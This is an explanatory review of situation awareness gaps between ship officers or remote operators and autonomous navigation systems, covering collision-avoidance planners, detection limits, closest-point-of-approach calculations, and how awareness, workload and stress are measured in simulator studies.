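# Situation awareness gaps between ship operators and autonomous navigation systems, and their effects on stress and decisions

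## What is a situation awareness gap on a ship?

A situation awareness gap on a ship is a difference between what the operator believes and what the navigation system is tracking, what it is doing or what course it has planned. The operator is the person supervising the ship's navigation, who may be an officer on the bridge or someone in a control room ashore, called a remote operations centre. The navigation system may be a simple autopilot that holds a heading, or software that detects traffic, plans an avoiding manoeuvre and steers the ship through it.

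The gap matters because the operator is still responsible for the ship. If the software misses a fishing boat and the operator does not know that it has, the operator will not steer around the boat either. An operator who does not expect a turn may also cancel one that was correct.

### The officer and the instruments

A ship at sea always has an officer of the watch, who runs the bridge on the master's behalf, usually for four or six hours at a time. The officer keeps a look-out, checks the ship's position against the planned route, decides whether another ship poses a risk of collision, changes course or speed if it does, and calls the master when in doubt. In open water an autopilot normally does the steering. *Future of Maritime Autonomy* (Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam) describes present-day work on board as a mixture of automated processes and human decisions and interventions, so awareness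 gaps can already occur on ships with crews.

Radar shows the range and bearing of whatever reflects its pulses. A single echo doesn't show where a ship is heading, so the officer, or more often the radar's computer, plots the echo over several minutes to work out the other ship's course and speed. These are used to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the distance at which the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time until then (TCPA). Radar can detect a ship without its cooperation, but waves and rain also produce echoes, which can hide a small wooden or plastic boat.

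The Automatic Identification System (AIS) relies on each ship to broadcast its identity, position, course and speed by radio. An officer can read another ship's name on the screen and can sometimes detect a ship that a headland hides from radar. But AIS shows only vessels with a working transmitter, and a fault in one ship's equipment can put errors on other ships' screens. A newer radio system, VDES, became an approved alternative in May 2026, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026), a meeting summary from a ship classification society.

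The electronic chart shows fixed features such as the coastline, depths and buoys, along with the planned route and the ship's current satellite position. It can warn of shallow water ahead if the area has been surveyed and someone on board has set the alarm.

An officer therefore builds a picture of the traffic from partial sources and checks them all against the view from the window. An autonomous navigation system uses much the same data and adds some of its own. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2026) lists day and night cameras, laser ranging and sound detectors among the common additions.

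The law governs what the officer does with the picture. The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs, contain 41 rules, according to *COLREG*, a page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other at first holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one ahead. Rule 5, as quoted in *COLREG* (2026), requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", and Rule 6 requires a safe speed without giving a figure. Much of the code leaves such details to seamanship. Officers must act early, for example, but they have to judge what "early" means for their ship, the channel and the conditions at the time.

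### Four degrees of autonomy

In 2018 the IMO defined four degrees of autonomy for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), its term for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. *The potential mental health effects of remote control* (Tam, Hopcraft and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the definitions, which determine most of the operator's job.

| Degree | The ship | The operator's job |
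|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated processes and decision support, seafarers on board | Runs the ship from the bridge, may leave some processes unsupervised for a time, stands ready to take control |
| 2 | Remote control, seafarers on board | Controls the ship from elsewhere, while the crew on board can take over |
| 3 | Remote control, no seafarers on board | Controls the ship from elsewhere, with no crew to fall back on |
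| 4 | Software makes the decisions and determines the actions | None in the definition; in practice, monitors from ashore and steps in when the software cannot cope |

Zhang and colleagues point out that people still support control and monitoring at the fourth degree of autonomy.

Researchers still use the four degrees, but IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) instead describes modes of operation for a ship's separate functions. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, an article for the industry body Shipping Australia, explains that a single label is misleading because one function can be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third still needs people on board. This arrangement can also change during a voyage with the traffic, the weather or the radio link. The operator has to keep track of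 each change.

### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness is an idea from aviation, and maritime researchers mostly use the definition that human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1995. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as three successive levels: perceiving the relevant things nearby, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

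Suppose that it is night, and a cargo ship is crossing from the right.

- Level 1, perception: the officer sees a red sidelight and two white masthead lights on the starboard bow, and finds the matching radar echo four miles off.
- Level 2, comprehension: the bearing of the lights is not changing, so the two ships are on course to collide, and the officer's own ship is the one that must give way.
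- Level 3, projection: the range is closing at 20 knots, which leaves about twelve minutes, and a turn to starboard now would take the ship safely behind the other's stern.

Each level needs the one before it, but an officer can get stuck at any of them. Grech, Horberry and Smith (2002), cited by Müller-Plath and colleagues, analysed accident reports and traced 71% of human errors to problems with situation awareness. Failures of perception appear most often in accident reports, but they may not be the most common kind. Müller-Plath and colleagues note that people can say after an accident what they did or did not see, but almost nobody can report having failed to project the situation into the future.

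Endsley was writing about people, but later work has extended the idea to machines. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) defines awareness as a capability of either a seafarer or an autonomous agent, and the MASS Code requires an autonomous navigation system to maintain its own awareness. The operator's picture of the surrounding water can therefore differ from the system's.

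### Four kinds of gap

Take the crossing ship again, this time with software steering and the officer supervising. Their pictures can come apart in four ways.

1. They detect different things. The officer can see the lamp of a small fishing boat that carries no AIS and whose radar echo is lost among the waves.
2. They judge the same things differently. Both have the crossing ship, but the software's settings accept a pass at half a mile and the officer wants a full mile.
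3. The operator does not know what the system will do next. The officer expects a turn to starboard at once, and the software's plan puts it three minutes later.
4. The operator is wrong about which mode is active or who has control. The officer is relying on the software to avoid the other ship, and it is in a mode that only follows the planned route.

Differences of judgement are hard to eliminate through engineering because the COLREGs leave so much open to interpretation. Song and colleagues describe work by Dreyer (2023), which found that navigators judged "safe speed" by how well they had the situation under control, not by a fixed figure. A programmer has to turn that judgement into something a computer can calculate, and some competent officers will disagree with whatever the programmer chooses.

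There can also be a more technical reason why operators don't know what the navigation system will do next. Zhang and colleagues blame complex models such as neural networks, whose decisions are opaque to operators and to seafarers on nearby ships. But simple software with a poor display could leave an officer just as uninformed.

Crews can be wrong about what mode a ship is in or what is controlling it even without advanced software. In 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa with its autopilot still on, while its crew believed the thrusters had failed.

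Either the officer or the software can be wrong. In the fishing boat example it is the software, but an officer busy with paperwork could equally miss a ship that the software has tracked for ten minutes. Both can also be wrong together. If the ship's gyrocompass drifts, the autopilot and the officer's display receive the same false heading, so the officer and the autopilot agree while the ship goes the wrong way. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the ship is safe, and agreement is useful only when the shared picture is right.

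An operator can also have good awareness of the sea and poor awareness of the system. An officer at the window may know about every ship within five miles but not that the software is about to change course. Müller-Plath and colleagues found something similar when 16 students with no nautical training took a simulated coaster along one route by hand and another on autopilot. On autopilot, the students were better at describing buildings on the shore ahead, but worse at stating how many ships the chart display marked as close and how the course would change at the next waypoint. The researchers did not test the buildings result for significance, so it is only suggestive, but the students seem to have been paying attention to the view outside the window.

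### Workload, stress and decision quality

Mental workload differs from stress. It is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Stress is the bodily and emotional response to demands that the person feels may be too much to cope with. An experienced officer navigating a familiar channel in heavy traffic can have a high workload and little stress. An officer on a quiet bridge who has just realised that the ship is not where it should be feels stress before the workload rises. Endsley and Jones (2011) list stress and mental overload separately among eight threats to awareness, a list that Müller-Plath and colleagues repeat.

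Neither stress nor workload is always harmful. Tam and colleagues cite research that found moderate stress good for productivity and health in shipping. They also cite experiments with automated cars in which drivers with too little to do grew tired, performed worse and became easier to distract. An operator can be underloaded for three hours and overloaded for the next two minutes, and the average workload over the watch would hide both.

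Decision quality, which is distinct from stress and awareness, means whether the operator intervenes when needed, in time, and with a safe and lawful manoeuvre. An officer can turn the wrong way while calm and well informed, or make the right decision while frightened. Assessing decision quality therefore requires a record of what the operator did, not just a stress reading or an awareness test score.

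### From gap to late action: a hypothesis

The usual worry about an awareness gap is that it leads the operator to act late or do the wrong thing, whether or not the operator notices it. Operators who notice the gap have to work out which picture is right, which takes extra mental effort when they may have little to spare. If they don't notice it, they stay falsely calm and don't check, because nothing seems to need checking.

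Tam and colleagues argued in 2021 that stress is most likely to spike when events suddenly prove a driver's awareness wrong, particularly as the driver re-engages with the vehicle, and that the resulting confusion often leads to poor decisions. Their evidence on mode confusion comes from automated cars and drones, and they infer that autonomous ships will be equally affected. Their nearest maritime evidence is accident data from 1989 to 1999, in which fatigue-related incidents clustered in the first week of a voyage and in the first four hours of a watch after a handover. This is weak evidence because a whole watch lasts only four hours on many ships.

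Researchers have since stated this claim with more certainty, without adding new measurements. Tam's group had argued by analogy, but in 2024 Song and colleagues wrote that the group had "found" that differences in awareness and trust between operators and autonomous systems could lead to high stress and wrong decisions. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that such discrepancies had been "shown" to raise cognitive stress and impair decision-making, citing only the review by Song and colleagues.

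The claim may still be true, since the analogy with cars is reasonable and the mechanism is plausible. But a ship's operator usually has minutes to act where a driver has seconds. The extra time might be enough to notice a gap and settle it with one look at the radar, or it might only leave the operator wrongly calm for longer. The claim also depends on several steps, and each needs its own evidence because any of them could fail separately. Supervising might not widen the gap, a gap might cause the operator little effort or worry, and an operator under strain might still turn in time.

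## How do an officer and a navigation system come to read the same traffic differently?

A collision-avoidance system works in a fixed order. Its sensors record the surroundings, detection software picks out objects, a tracker works out how each one is moving, a prediction step extends that movement into the future, and a planner chooses a manoeuvre. Each step uses only the output of the one before it. If the detector misses a kayak, the planner chooses a manoeuvre as if the kayak weren't there. An officer does all of this too, but in no fixed order, and can stop halfway through planning to look out of the window again.

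### Sensing and detection

*Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Danish Maritime Authority, points out that the usual instruments can miss kayaks, surfers, containers lost overboard, and boats with neither a radar reflector nor an AIS transmitter. Cameras can fill some of this gap. On Danish ferries, the researchers' thermal cameras showed other ships clearly even an hour after sunset. But thermal images don't show the red, green and white of the navigation lights, which tell an officer which way a ship is pointing. A system therefore also needs colour cameras, which suffer from glare.

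Officers rely mostly on their eyes. Hareide (2018) presented eye-tracking figures in a Norwegian navy talk, *Navigatørens øyebevegelser*, showing that navigators spent 64.8% of their viewing time looking outside, 24.8% looking at the electronic chart and only 4.4% looking at the radar. A system that depends on radar and AIS works from quite different information.

Officers also use what they hear, although an operator ashore may miss some of it. If a crossing ship radios that it is about to slow down to pick up a pilot, the officer can immediately plan for the change. An automated planner that takes in only positions and speeds will keep using the old speed until the ship slows, so its manoeuvre may look senseless to the officer in the meantime.

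Detection software can also fail where a person would not expect it to. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector for a marina camera that reached an average precision of about 95%, a score that combines missed ships and false alarms. The detector still sometimes missed large vessels that were not in its training images, ships in extreme sun glare, and ships in zoomed-in pictures that filled at least half the frame and ran off its edge. A person would also struggle with the glare, but would rarely overlook a ship that takes up so much of the view. Officers who assume that the software has trouble with the same scenes they do will misjudge when it is likely to miss a ship.

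### Human and electronic lookouts compared

Blanke and colleagues compared ferry navigators with a neural network trained to find ships and buoys. The navigators wore glasses that recorded where they looked, while cameras filmed the view ahead. The researchers later ran the footage through the network, which examines the whole picture at once instead of looking at one thing after another as a person does. On average, the network classified an object 24 seconds before the navigator's gaze first settled on it (30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys).

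The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. Under the normal curve that the researchers fitted to the results, the navigator would have detected more than a quarter of the objects first. The calculation leaves out objects that only the navigator or only the network detected, and the network missed many distant ones. In a separate check on 111 images, it found every nearby ship and buoy, but only about two-thirds of the distant ships and a third of the distant buoys. It also reported 34 ships that did not exist, many of them clouds or distant land.

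A navigator's gaze is also not the same as awareness, because the navigator may already have known about a ship from the radar. The glasses could not show which object on a screen the navigator was looking at, and they worked only in daylight.

Newer comparisons are no more conclusive. SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026) reports on a five-day Mediterranean voyage during which an assessor from Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, checked Orca AI's camera lookout against radar, AIS and visual watchkeeping. Across 98 observations and 739 targets, the article says 94% of the system's detections were real (precision) and the system detected 98.6% of real targets (recall). But it also gives 635 correct detections out of the 739 targets, or 86%, so the figures cannot all describe the same set. The list of real targets came partly from Orca AI's own screen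 and recordings, and it would omit any boat that every source missed. The article gives no score for the officers, so it can't show which lookout was better.

In *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety*, published by the manufacturer ABB, Tervo and Lehtovaara report that a zoom camera can detect a seven-metre pleasure craft at 5.7 kilometres, compared with 2.6 kilometres for a human lookout. However, they calculated the human distance from the minimum eyesight standard for deck officers and did not test a lookout at sea. At full zoom the camera covers only 2.3 degrees of the horizon, so something else has to point it in the right direction first.

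People make false detections too. Marine Technology Magazine's *Safety @ Sea* (2025) describes a drone trial in which software correctly identified mannequins floating off a coast, while human observers mistook buoys, lobster pots and reflections for people.

### Tracking and the closest point of approach

Once the system has detected another ship, its tracker measures how that ship is moving by combining successive positions. An officer can plot the ship on radar or watch whether its bearing changes. The officer and the system then both have to work out how close the two ships will pass.

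Let the other ship be x miles east and y miles north of own ship. Let a and b be the other ship's eastward and northward speeds minus own ship's. If neither ship changes course or speed:

TCPA = −(xa + yb) / (a² + b²)

CPA = √[(x + a × TCPA)² + (y + b × TCPA)²]

Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots. The other ship is 4 nautical miles east and 5 north of it, heading west at 12 knots. Relative to own ship, the other is moving west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots, so a and b are both −12. TCPA is (48 + 60) / (144 + 144) = 0.375 hours, or 22.5 minutes. By then the other ship will be half a nautical mile west and half a nautical mile north of own ship, so the CPA is √0.5, or about 0.71 nautical miles.

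A system with a half-mile limit holds its course, while an officer who wants a full mile sees a risk of collision with a ship to starboard and therefore a duty to give way. The view from the bridge may strengthen that impression, because the other ship's bearing shifts only from 39 to 34 degrees in the first ten minutes.

The COLREGs set no figure for passing distance or safe speed. Rule 8, as *Aeolus Ocean* (2023) quotes it, requires only action that results in "passing at a safe distance", so an officer and a navigation system can differ without either being simply mistaken. The officer on watch may not know what limit the software uses.

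Even an officer and a system with the same limit can disagree if their measurements differ slightly. If the other ship is actually doing 11 knots, the CPA drops to 0.43 miles and the system with the half-mile limit should act. At 13 knots, the CPA rises to 0.96 miles, which would nearly satisfy the officer.

The officer and the system can also disagree about how far to turn. Turning five degrees to starboard would raise the CPA to almost a mile, but Rule 8 calls for a change large enough for the other ship to notice. An officer who would have turned 30 degrees might not recognise a five-degree turn as an avoiding manoeuvre.

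### Predicting the other ship

The CPA formula works only if both ships keep their course and speed, and many planners make the same assumption about other ships. In *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro presented a design that later researchers have often used. In its basic form, it assumes that each ship will hold its latest course and speed, which they acknowledge can be a poor and potentially dangerous assumption.

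As a precaution, their planner can test each manoeuvre against several possible movements of the other ship. The other ship might go one metre per second faster or slower, head three degrees to either side, or turn to starboard, as the COLREGs may require. In the crossing above, the CPA would fall to about 0.15 miles if the other ship went one metre per second slower. When Johansen and colleagues added the speed and course variations to a simulation with several crossing ships, own ship stopped and waited for the others to pass. An officer used to the basic version would not have expected own ship to stop.

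Other designs also account for uncertainty. Tengesdal (2020), in *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario-based MPC*, estimates the probability of a collision from the uncertainty in each ship's position and velocity. *Integrating a Digital Twin Concept in the Zero Emission Sea Transporter* (2024) mentions a simulator that estimates other ships' intentions with a Bayesian network, which updates the odds of each possible intention as evidence comes in.

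An officer can anticipate a ship that no sensor has found yet. Blanke and colleagues describe a navigator on the ferry between Elsinore and Helsingborg who knew from experience that large, fast ships might come round the headland at Kronborg Castle, and kept watching it. The headland can hide approaching ships from both eyes and radar. A straight-line prediction needs a track to start from, so the planner can't avoid a ship until AIS or radar picks it up. If the ferry slowed down there, the officer would see a sensible precaution, while the software would register a departure from the planned speed. Experience can also mislead. An officer who expects a local ferry to give way because it always has may be slow to notice when it doesn't.

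### Choosing the manoeuvre

The planner of Johansen and colleagues doesn't reason from rule to rule as a cadet would. It simulates a set of possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest total cost. The standard set combines 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, with four engine commands: normal speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 candidates, including carrying on as planned. The costs are:

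- collision risk, which rises as the predicted distance shrinks and the danger gets closer in time, and also with the square of the ships' relative speed
- breaking the head-on or crossing rule
- running aground, according to the chart
- departing from the planned speed
- departing from the planned course, with a higher charge for turning to port
- changing the previous speed command
- changing the previous course command

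The planner combines the first two costs for each ship at each moment, takes the worst result, and then adds the remaining costs. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that simply adds seven costs. It has no cost for grounding, and it has one for transitions as well as one for breaking the COLREGs.

The planner's response to traffic depends largely on two distances chosen by whoever tunes it. It counts collision risk only within a "safe" distance and applies COLREGs penalties only within a "close" distance. In the crossing above, with the safe distance set at half a mile, the planner counts no collision risk for holding course. If the close distance is two miles, holding course still incurs a penalty for breaking the crossing rule, so the planner may turn the ship. If the close distance is less than a mile, there is no penalty and the ship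 holds its course.

In one simulation by Johansen and colleagues, two ships met head-on, far enough apart that the COLREGs did not apply. Own ship turned to port because that kept it nearer its route and away from shallow water. In another run, it turned to port and passed ahead of five crossing ships and behind a sixth. A lower penalty for slowing down could have made it wait for all six. An officer who has learned to turn to starboard and pass behind would probably want to intervene in both cases, even though the planner was working as designed.

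The total cost does not show why the ship is turning. Two encounters with invented numbers illustrate this. In the first, a ship coming from port fails to give way and a collision is likely. In the second, a ship coming from starboard would pass safely, but close enough for the crossing rule to apply.

| Cost | First: hold course | First: turn to starboard | Second: hold course | Second: turn to starboard |
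|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a rule | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned course | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Changing the previous command | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

The turn and the totals are the same in both encounters, but only the first should alarm the officer. The chosen manoeuvre's cost of 10 doesn't distinguish them either, because it is only the penalty for leaving the route and doesn't reflect the other ship. The reason for the turn is in the cost it avoided, so someone has to compare the chosen manoeuvre with a rejected one, term by term. Jose and colleagues built a display that makes this comparison and tried it with four officers.

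The planner also works out less of a manoeuvre in advance than an officer might assume. An officer thinks of the whole sequence: turn now, pass behind the other ship, then return to the route. In the basic design, each candidate keeps the same course change and engine command throughout the simulation, and the planner chooses again every five seconds. The ship returns to its route when that option scores best, so the planner may not yet have calculated when the ship will turn back.

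### Navigators' reactions to suggested manoeuvres

In an earlier trial, described in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (2022), Aylward, Weber and colleagues put 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, in a bridge simulator with software from the manufacturer Wärtsilä. The software suggested changes of course or speed and could show on the chart how a manoeuvre would unfold, but the navigators made the decisions. They sailed scenarios of about 25 minutes with three ships in calm, clear weather, some with the software and some without.

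The researchers set a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 20 to 24 minutes. With those settings, the software would presumably have made no suggestion for the crossing at 0.71 miles. It received AIS data but no radar data, and it assumed that other ships would hold their course and speed.

The software's suggestions matched the navigators' own plans most of the time, which they liked. One called it a "buddy". If a suggestion clashed with their plan early in a scenario, they quickly disregarded the software and even called it potentially dangerous. They seemed more tolerant of strange suggestions later if the early ones had matched. That tolerance could become a problem at sea, because agreement in easy traffic is weak evidence that the software will cope in harder traffic.

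The navigators all agreed that the software had no seamanship, which for them included thinking about how their own actions would affect other ships. It solved the problem from own ship's position and did not account for how the other ships might have to respond to each other. The navigators wanted to know how and why it had produced a suggestion, and the phrase "black box" came up several times.

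These are opinions from group interviews, not measurements of how well the navigators steered. Fifteen of the 19 had also said beforehand that they felt positive about decision support. Still, they identified the straight-line assumption as a weakness even in scenarios simple enough for it to work quite well.

### Hazards that a geometric planner misses

Even a perfect track of an object doesn't include what the object means. An officer who sees a diver's flag on a buoy knows that there may be people under the water, while a geometric planner treats the buoy only as a small object to steer around.

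In *Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025), Christensen, Tufte and colleagues tried to fill this gap with vision-language models, which can describe a picture and reason about it. They used 40 harbour scenes photographed from a small research vessel, ten each with diver flags, people in the water, fires and signs such as keep-out notices. They added the fires and signs with an image generator. The models had to identify the hazard, explain what it implied and suggest what to do. Two settings reached the highest score, about 0.87 out of 1, and the quicker one took 30 seconds. Two faster models scored 0.83 in about six and seven seconds. GPT-5, which was also the highest-scoring model, marked each answer by comparing it with one written by people.

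Picking a path was harder. Each picture showed up to 15 numbered paths that kept to open water, and the model could also choose to stay put. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene. The best model chose an option they found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard and 45% for always staying put. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap.

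Most of the poor answers involved small, inconspicuous hazards. Almost 64% of the answers about diver flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1.4% of those about fires, though newer models may do better. Some of the poor answers about diver flags still advised slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator could easily believe that the model had recognised the flag when it had not.

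The researchers also tested a takeover on the water, in five runs past a diver flag. Someone raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and the vessel began to follow it at one knot. An operator in a remote operations centre then took control with a joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. The equipment worked as intended, but the model took around 30 seconds to respond. A ship doing 12 knots would travel about 185 metres in that time. The runs covered only one scenario and used a manual alert, so they did not test whether the software would notice the flag unprompted, or whether an operator busy with something else would take over in time.

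## How are awareness, workload and stress measured?

Researchers can't directly observe an officer's awareness of the traffic, so they infer it from answers, ratings, behaviour or bodily signals. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 reviews from healthcare, driving and other fields and counted 38 tools. With the best-supported tools, researchers ask people questions about the situation and check the answers. Most of the other tools have little supporting evidence.

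### SAGAT: questions in a frozen simulator

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulator without warning and blanks the displays and the view outside. The officer answers questions from memory, and then the simulation resumes.

The test comes from aviation. Motz, Dalinger and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT*, adapted it for ships. In a bridge simulator in Newfoundland, 26 experienced mariners each sailed four scenarios of 21.5 to 25 minutes, two on a traditional bridge and two on one that combined radar, AIS and route information. Each scenario had four freezes with four questions at each. The questions covered all three levels of awareness:

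- Level 1, perception: where is your ship now, and what course is the highlighted vessel on?
- Level 2, comprehension: how far is it to the next waypoint?
- Level 3, projection: what is the highlighted vessel's CPA, and in how many minutes will you reach the pilot station?

Officers answered by typing a number, clicking on a chart or choosing from a list. Because each officer had steered differently and faced slightly different traffic, a computer had to work out the correct answers from the GPS and AIS signals at that moment. The score is the share of correct answers, so nine right out of 16 gives 56%. Someone has to decide beforehand how close an estimate must be to count as right.

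The sorting of questions into levels is debatable. A radar display can show the CPA, so an officer might answer that "projection" question by remembering a number, without picturing where the ships will go. Motz and colleagues took the higher scores at level 1 as a sign that the test was valid, but those questions may have been easier.

Moens and colleagues recommend random freezes of no more than two minutes, three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions per freeze and a separate score for each level of awareness. Few ship studies will meet all these recommendations. Motz and colleagues asked only four questions per freeze, always froze the simulator at the change of watch and at the end, and repeated the same 16 questions in every scenario, so the officers could have learned what to memorise. Seaways' *Bridging the gap* (2024) describes a training version that pauses at critical moments.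 This suits teaching, but trainees who know the pattern can prepare for the pauses.

Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected in 85.5% of cases, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. These figures depend on the researchers' expectations being right. All the evidence for the test's validity comes from reviews that appear to be by Mica Endsley, who devised it. SA Technologies, a company she founded, lists her 2020 and 2021 meta-analyses. Moens and colleagues raise the question of the reviews' independence, but note that they cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

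### SPAM: questions without a freeze

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. The experimenter asks one question at a time, perhaps by phoning as the ship's master, and records the answer and how long it took. An officer who already knows which ship will pass closest answers at once. One who knows where to look needs a few seconds, and one who has lost track of the traffic needs longer.

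This suits supervision because an officer doesn't have to memorise everything a screen can show. But a slow answer can also mean that the officer was busy. Officers may postpone a question until they have time, which tends to shift the measurements to quieter moments.

SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. It also disturbed people more than its design might suggest. Its questions harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT. Some participants still find the SAGAT freezes disruptive, and the method can't be used on a real ship because the ship can't be frozen.

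### SART: rating one's own awareness

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), officers rate the situation and themselves after the task. The full version has ten items, each scored from 1 to 7. Three cover demand, such as how suddenly the situation might change, in the wording given by Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*. Four cover the supply of attention, including spare mental capacity, and three cover understanding. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* gives the formula:

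SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART scores range from −14 to 46. Suppose an officer steering by hand in traffic reports 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply. The score is 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. With the navigation system steering, the same officer reports 6 for demand and the same ratings for understanding and supply. The score rises to 29, although the officer understands no more than before. A study that uses SART to compare manual and automated steering can therefore find better "awareness" when only demand has fallen.

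Officers can't lower their self-ratings to account for a boat they never noticed. Most of the studies in the meta-review found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and the question-based tests. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence, and a good outcome can inflate them.

Confidence is still worth recording next to a checked answer, because an officer who is wrong will probably look at the radar again if unsure, but not if certain. Mahadevan, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Situational Awareness in Relation to Advanced Navigation Systems*, describe a SAGAT tool that collects a confidence rating for every answer. They tried it on 20 nautical students and 20 experienced navigators, but the paper reports the method, not the scores.

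### NASA-TLX: rating workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire. After a task, the operator rates six scales from 0 to 100. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the operator also picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight. The weighted score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. In an invented example where the sum is 850, the score is about 57.

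| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 15 | 850 |

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average, which here is only 43. Readers therefore need to know which version each study used before comparing scores.

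Of the six workload scales, only frustration relates to stress, and the total score combines it with the other five. Motz and colleagues collected a single set of ratings at the end of a scenario, which also can't show when the workload rose.

### Heart, skin, brain and eyes

Sensors can monitor an operator continuously without the need for questions. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN (2024) describes using them alongside its ship simulators. Each signal has a usual interpretation, but several other things can cause it.

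| Signal | What the sensor records | Usual interpretation | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Heart rate, and how much the interval between beats varies | A faster, more even beat suggests effort or stress | Movement, posture, caffeine |
| Skin conductance | Tiny changes in sweat, usually on the hand | A rise suggests arousal | Heat, movement, any surprise |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp, split into frequency bands | Shifts between bands suggest mental effort or drowsiness | Blinking, tension in the jaw or neck |
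| fNIRS | Near-infrared light returning from the outer brain, which varies with oxygen in the blood | More oxygenated blood suggests that the area is working harder | Blood flow in the scalp, head movement |
| Pupils and blinks | Pupil width and blink rate | Wider pupils suggest effort; frequent blinks suggest fatigue | Light, emotion |

None of these is a pure measure of stress, because stress depends partly on whether the person feels able to cope. An officer's heart can beat faster because of fear, a hard task or greater alertness. In two of the three studies in the meta-review that compared heart rate with SAGAT, people with faster heart rates had better awareness scores. A researcher who treated heart rate alone as a sign of stress could have concluded that those people were doing worse.

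Eye measurements have a similar problem. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021), a review of 80 studies, 25 of them maritime, lists light, emotion, muscular fatigue and mental workload among the influences on pupil size. On the bridge at night, an officer's pupils will change with every glance from the dark window to a bright screen.

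Brain signals have the same ambiguity. In nine experiments on remote ship operation, *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* found that power in two EEG bands rose and fell with the operators' NASA-TLX ratings. This supports using EEG to measure workload, but it doesn't show that those bands measure stress, because NASA-TLX mostly doesn't measure stress.

A more convincing stress measurement would start with a resting baseline for each person, use several signals at once, and include a question about how threatened or overwhelmed the person felt. It would also record when the signals changed, because discovering an awareness gap can't have caused a change that came before the discovery.

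### Measuring the gap itself

SAGAT compares the operator's understanding with the true situation, not with the navigation system's picture of it. For example, an officer may have to mark every nearby vessel on a chart when the simulation freezes. If a small fishing boat lies two miles ahead and the officer leaves it out, that counts as an error even if the navigation system also missed the boat.

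| Officer | Navigation system | SAGAT answer | Awareness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the boat | Tracks it | Right | No |
| Marks the boat | Has missed it | Right | Yes |
| Leaves it out | Tracks it | Wrong | Yes |
| Leaves it out | Has missed it | Wrong | No |

An officer can get a perfect situation awareness score despite a gap between their understanding and the navigation system's, or a poor score without such a gap. Two officers with the same score may also need different help, one with watching the sea and the other with understanding the software.

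A direct measure would compare the operator's understanding of the situation with the system's data at the same moment. Each time the simulation was frozen, the experimenter could save the system's log of the ships it was tracking, their predicted closest points of approach (CPAs), the chosen manoeuvre and the active mode. The operator would mark the ships on a blank chart, estimate their CPAs, and state what own ship was about to do and which mode was on. The experimenter could then compare the operator's answers with the log, and both with the actual situation in the simulator.

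Answers about the system's manoeuvre and mode can be checked against its actual state, so an ordinary SAGAT test can measure those parts of the gap if it includes questions about them. Müller-Plath and colleagues did something close to this when they asked students how the autopilot would change course at the next waypoint.

The officer should also say which ships the system is tracking, because an officer who marks a fishing boat correctly may not know that the software has missed it.

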